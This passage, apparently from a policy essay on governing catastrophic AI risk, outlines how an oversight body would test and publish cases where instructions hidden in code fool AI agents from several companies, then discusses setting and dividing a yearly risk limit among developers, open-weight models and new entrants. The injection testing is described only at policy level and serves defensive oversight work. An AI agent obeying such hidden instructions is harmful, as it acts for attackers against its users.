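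6. Publish the results and the gaps. The owner reports the 60 shared failures and states that nobody has studied whether agents would spread the instruction. It gives no probability of disaster, because it does not know how often attackers would try this. It needs the companies' advice on which details are dangerous to reveal, and the power to publish the rest over their objections.

7. Get somebody to act. The owner asks the developers to correct the weakness and the hosting company to scan its code, and sets a deadline for both. It needs evidence that the changes work, so it repeats the test with new instructions. It also needs the power to require written replies, and either to order improvements itself or to refer the matter to a regulator that can.

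The owner would learn something valuable at the fifth step, even though it still could not estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Step three would probably cost much less than that test and might be enough to persuade one of the developers to test instructions in code. But the procedure would miss any danger nobody suggested at the second step.

The owner would need information from governments as well as companies to estimate a probability later. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. Of the existing bodies that oversee AI, the EU's AI Office probably comes closest to having the powers in the list.

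### Who should set the limit

None of these steps settles how much risk the public should accept from all the developers together. Ziosi and colleagues describe one technique, risk bearing capacity, which is the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. A developer could use it to protect its shareholders, but it would be a poor way to decide how many other people's lives to put at risk.

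Taxpayers would also bear much of the cost. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects private insurers to cope with disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Governments would have to provide most of the cover for larger ones. This is a good reason for elected legislators to set the total tolerance, ideally after public consultation.

Anyone assessing the total would get only limited help from other industries. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, regulators have set limits by considering the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, copying limits from other fields, or weighing costs against benefits. The acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

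The body that estimates the risk should not also set the limit, because it might choose a limit that its estimate already meets. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate instead. To guard against this, the owner could use the upper end of each plausible range. If Alder's risk might be between 0.05 and 0.4 per cent, the owner would count it as 0.4 per cent.

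### Dividing the limit among developers

Campos and colleagues compare a risk tolerance to a budget, which one developer can divide among its models' different capabilities. *CENTRY* (2026) divides a similar budget among the data, hardware and models in a single AI system. Legislators could extend the idea to a whole industry.

Suppose the total limit is 1 per cent a year. The owner can stay within it without knowing how the failures are related, as long as the shares add up to no more than 1 per cent. This is because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. The method works only if the estimates are right and the shares cover every source of risk, including interactions.

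| Source of risk | Share of the yearly limit |
|---|---|
| Five existing developers, 0.1% each | 0.5% |
| Interactions between companies | 0.2% |
| Open-weight models | 0.2% |
| New developers | 0.1% |

American rules for rocket launches once set separate risk limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast pressure. A single limit of 100 in a million, roughly their total, later replaced them. An operator could then accept more risk from debris if it reduced the risk from gas.

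Equal shares are simple, but a developer with many customers might find 0.1 per cent much harder to meet than a small developer would. Shares in proportion to revenue would favour companies that are already large. An auction would let a developer that could reduce its risk cheaply leave more of the limit for others, but a rich company might buy most of it. Trading would also require everyone to trust that 0.1 per cent meant the same thing at each company.

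Lloyd's ties the limit to each syndicate's finances. Under its 2026 guidance, a syndicate's estimated loss in most of the scenarios should not exceed 80 per cent of a measure of its capital plus profit before reinsurance is counted, or 30 per cent afterwards. A syndicate that wants to risk more therefore needs more capital or profit. AI developers could earn larger shares by setting money aside for victims, although money is a poor remedy for mass deaths.

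New entrants are a reason to keep part of the limit in reserve. If the five existing developers used the whole 1 per cent at 0.2 per cent each, a sixth with the same share would raise the total to 1.2 per cent. Staying within the limit would mean cutting all six shares to about 0.17 per cent, which would give the existing five a strong motive to keep the newcomer out. With a reserve, one developer could enter at 0.1 per cent without reducing the others' shares. Shares could also expire each year so that the owner could make room for more developers.

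Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are hard to account for in yearly shares. Their developers cannot withdraw the copies, so the risk continues for years. If developers release one such model a year, and each adds 0.02 per cent a year for ten years, the ten models in use by the tenth year take up the whole 0.2 per cent share. The owner should therefore, before a model's release, count the risk over its expected life.

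Two similar open-weight models may add little more risk than one, because the same attackers could use either. Counting the full risk of both would then be too strict. But if the second model were counted as adding no risk, developers could excuse a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's, much as some competitor clauses already allow. One answer would be to assign a group of similar models a single share of the total risk and make each developer responsible for part of it.

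Risk from foreign developers outside the owner's control would also count towards the limit. If their models alone posed a risk of more than 1 per cent a year, no domestic rule could keep the total within the limit, and governments would have to negotiate.

No one could yet check shares as small as 0.1 per cent from experience. A developer would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe for its record alone to give 95 per cent confidence that its yearly risk was below that level. For now, the owner could set limits on things it can test, such as how many of 1,000 hidden instructions may fool agents from more than one company. New developers and publishers of open-weight models could take the same test before release.
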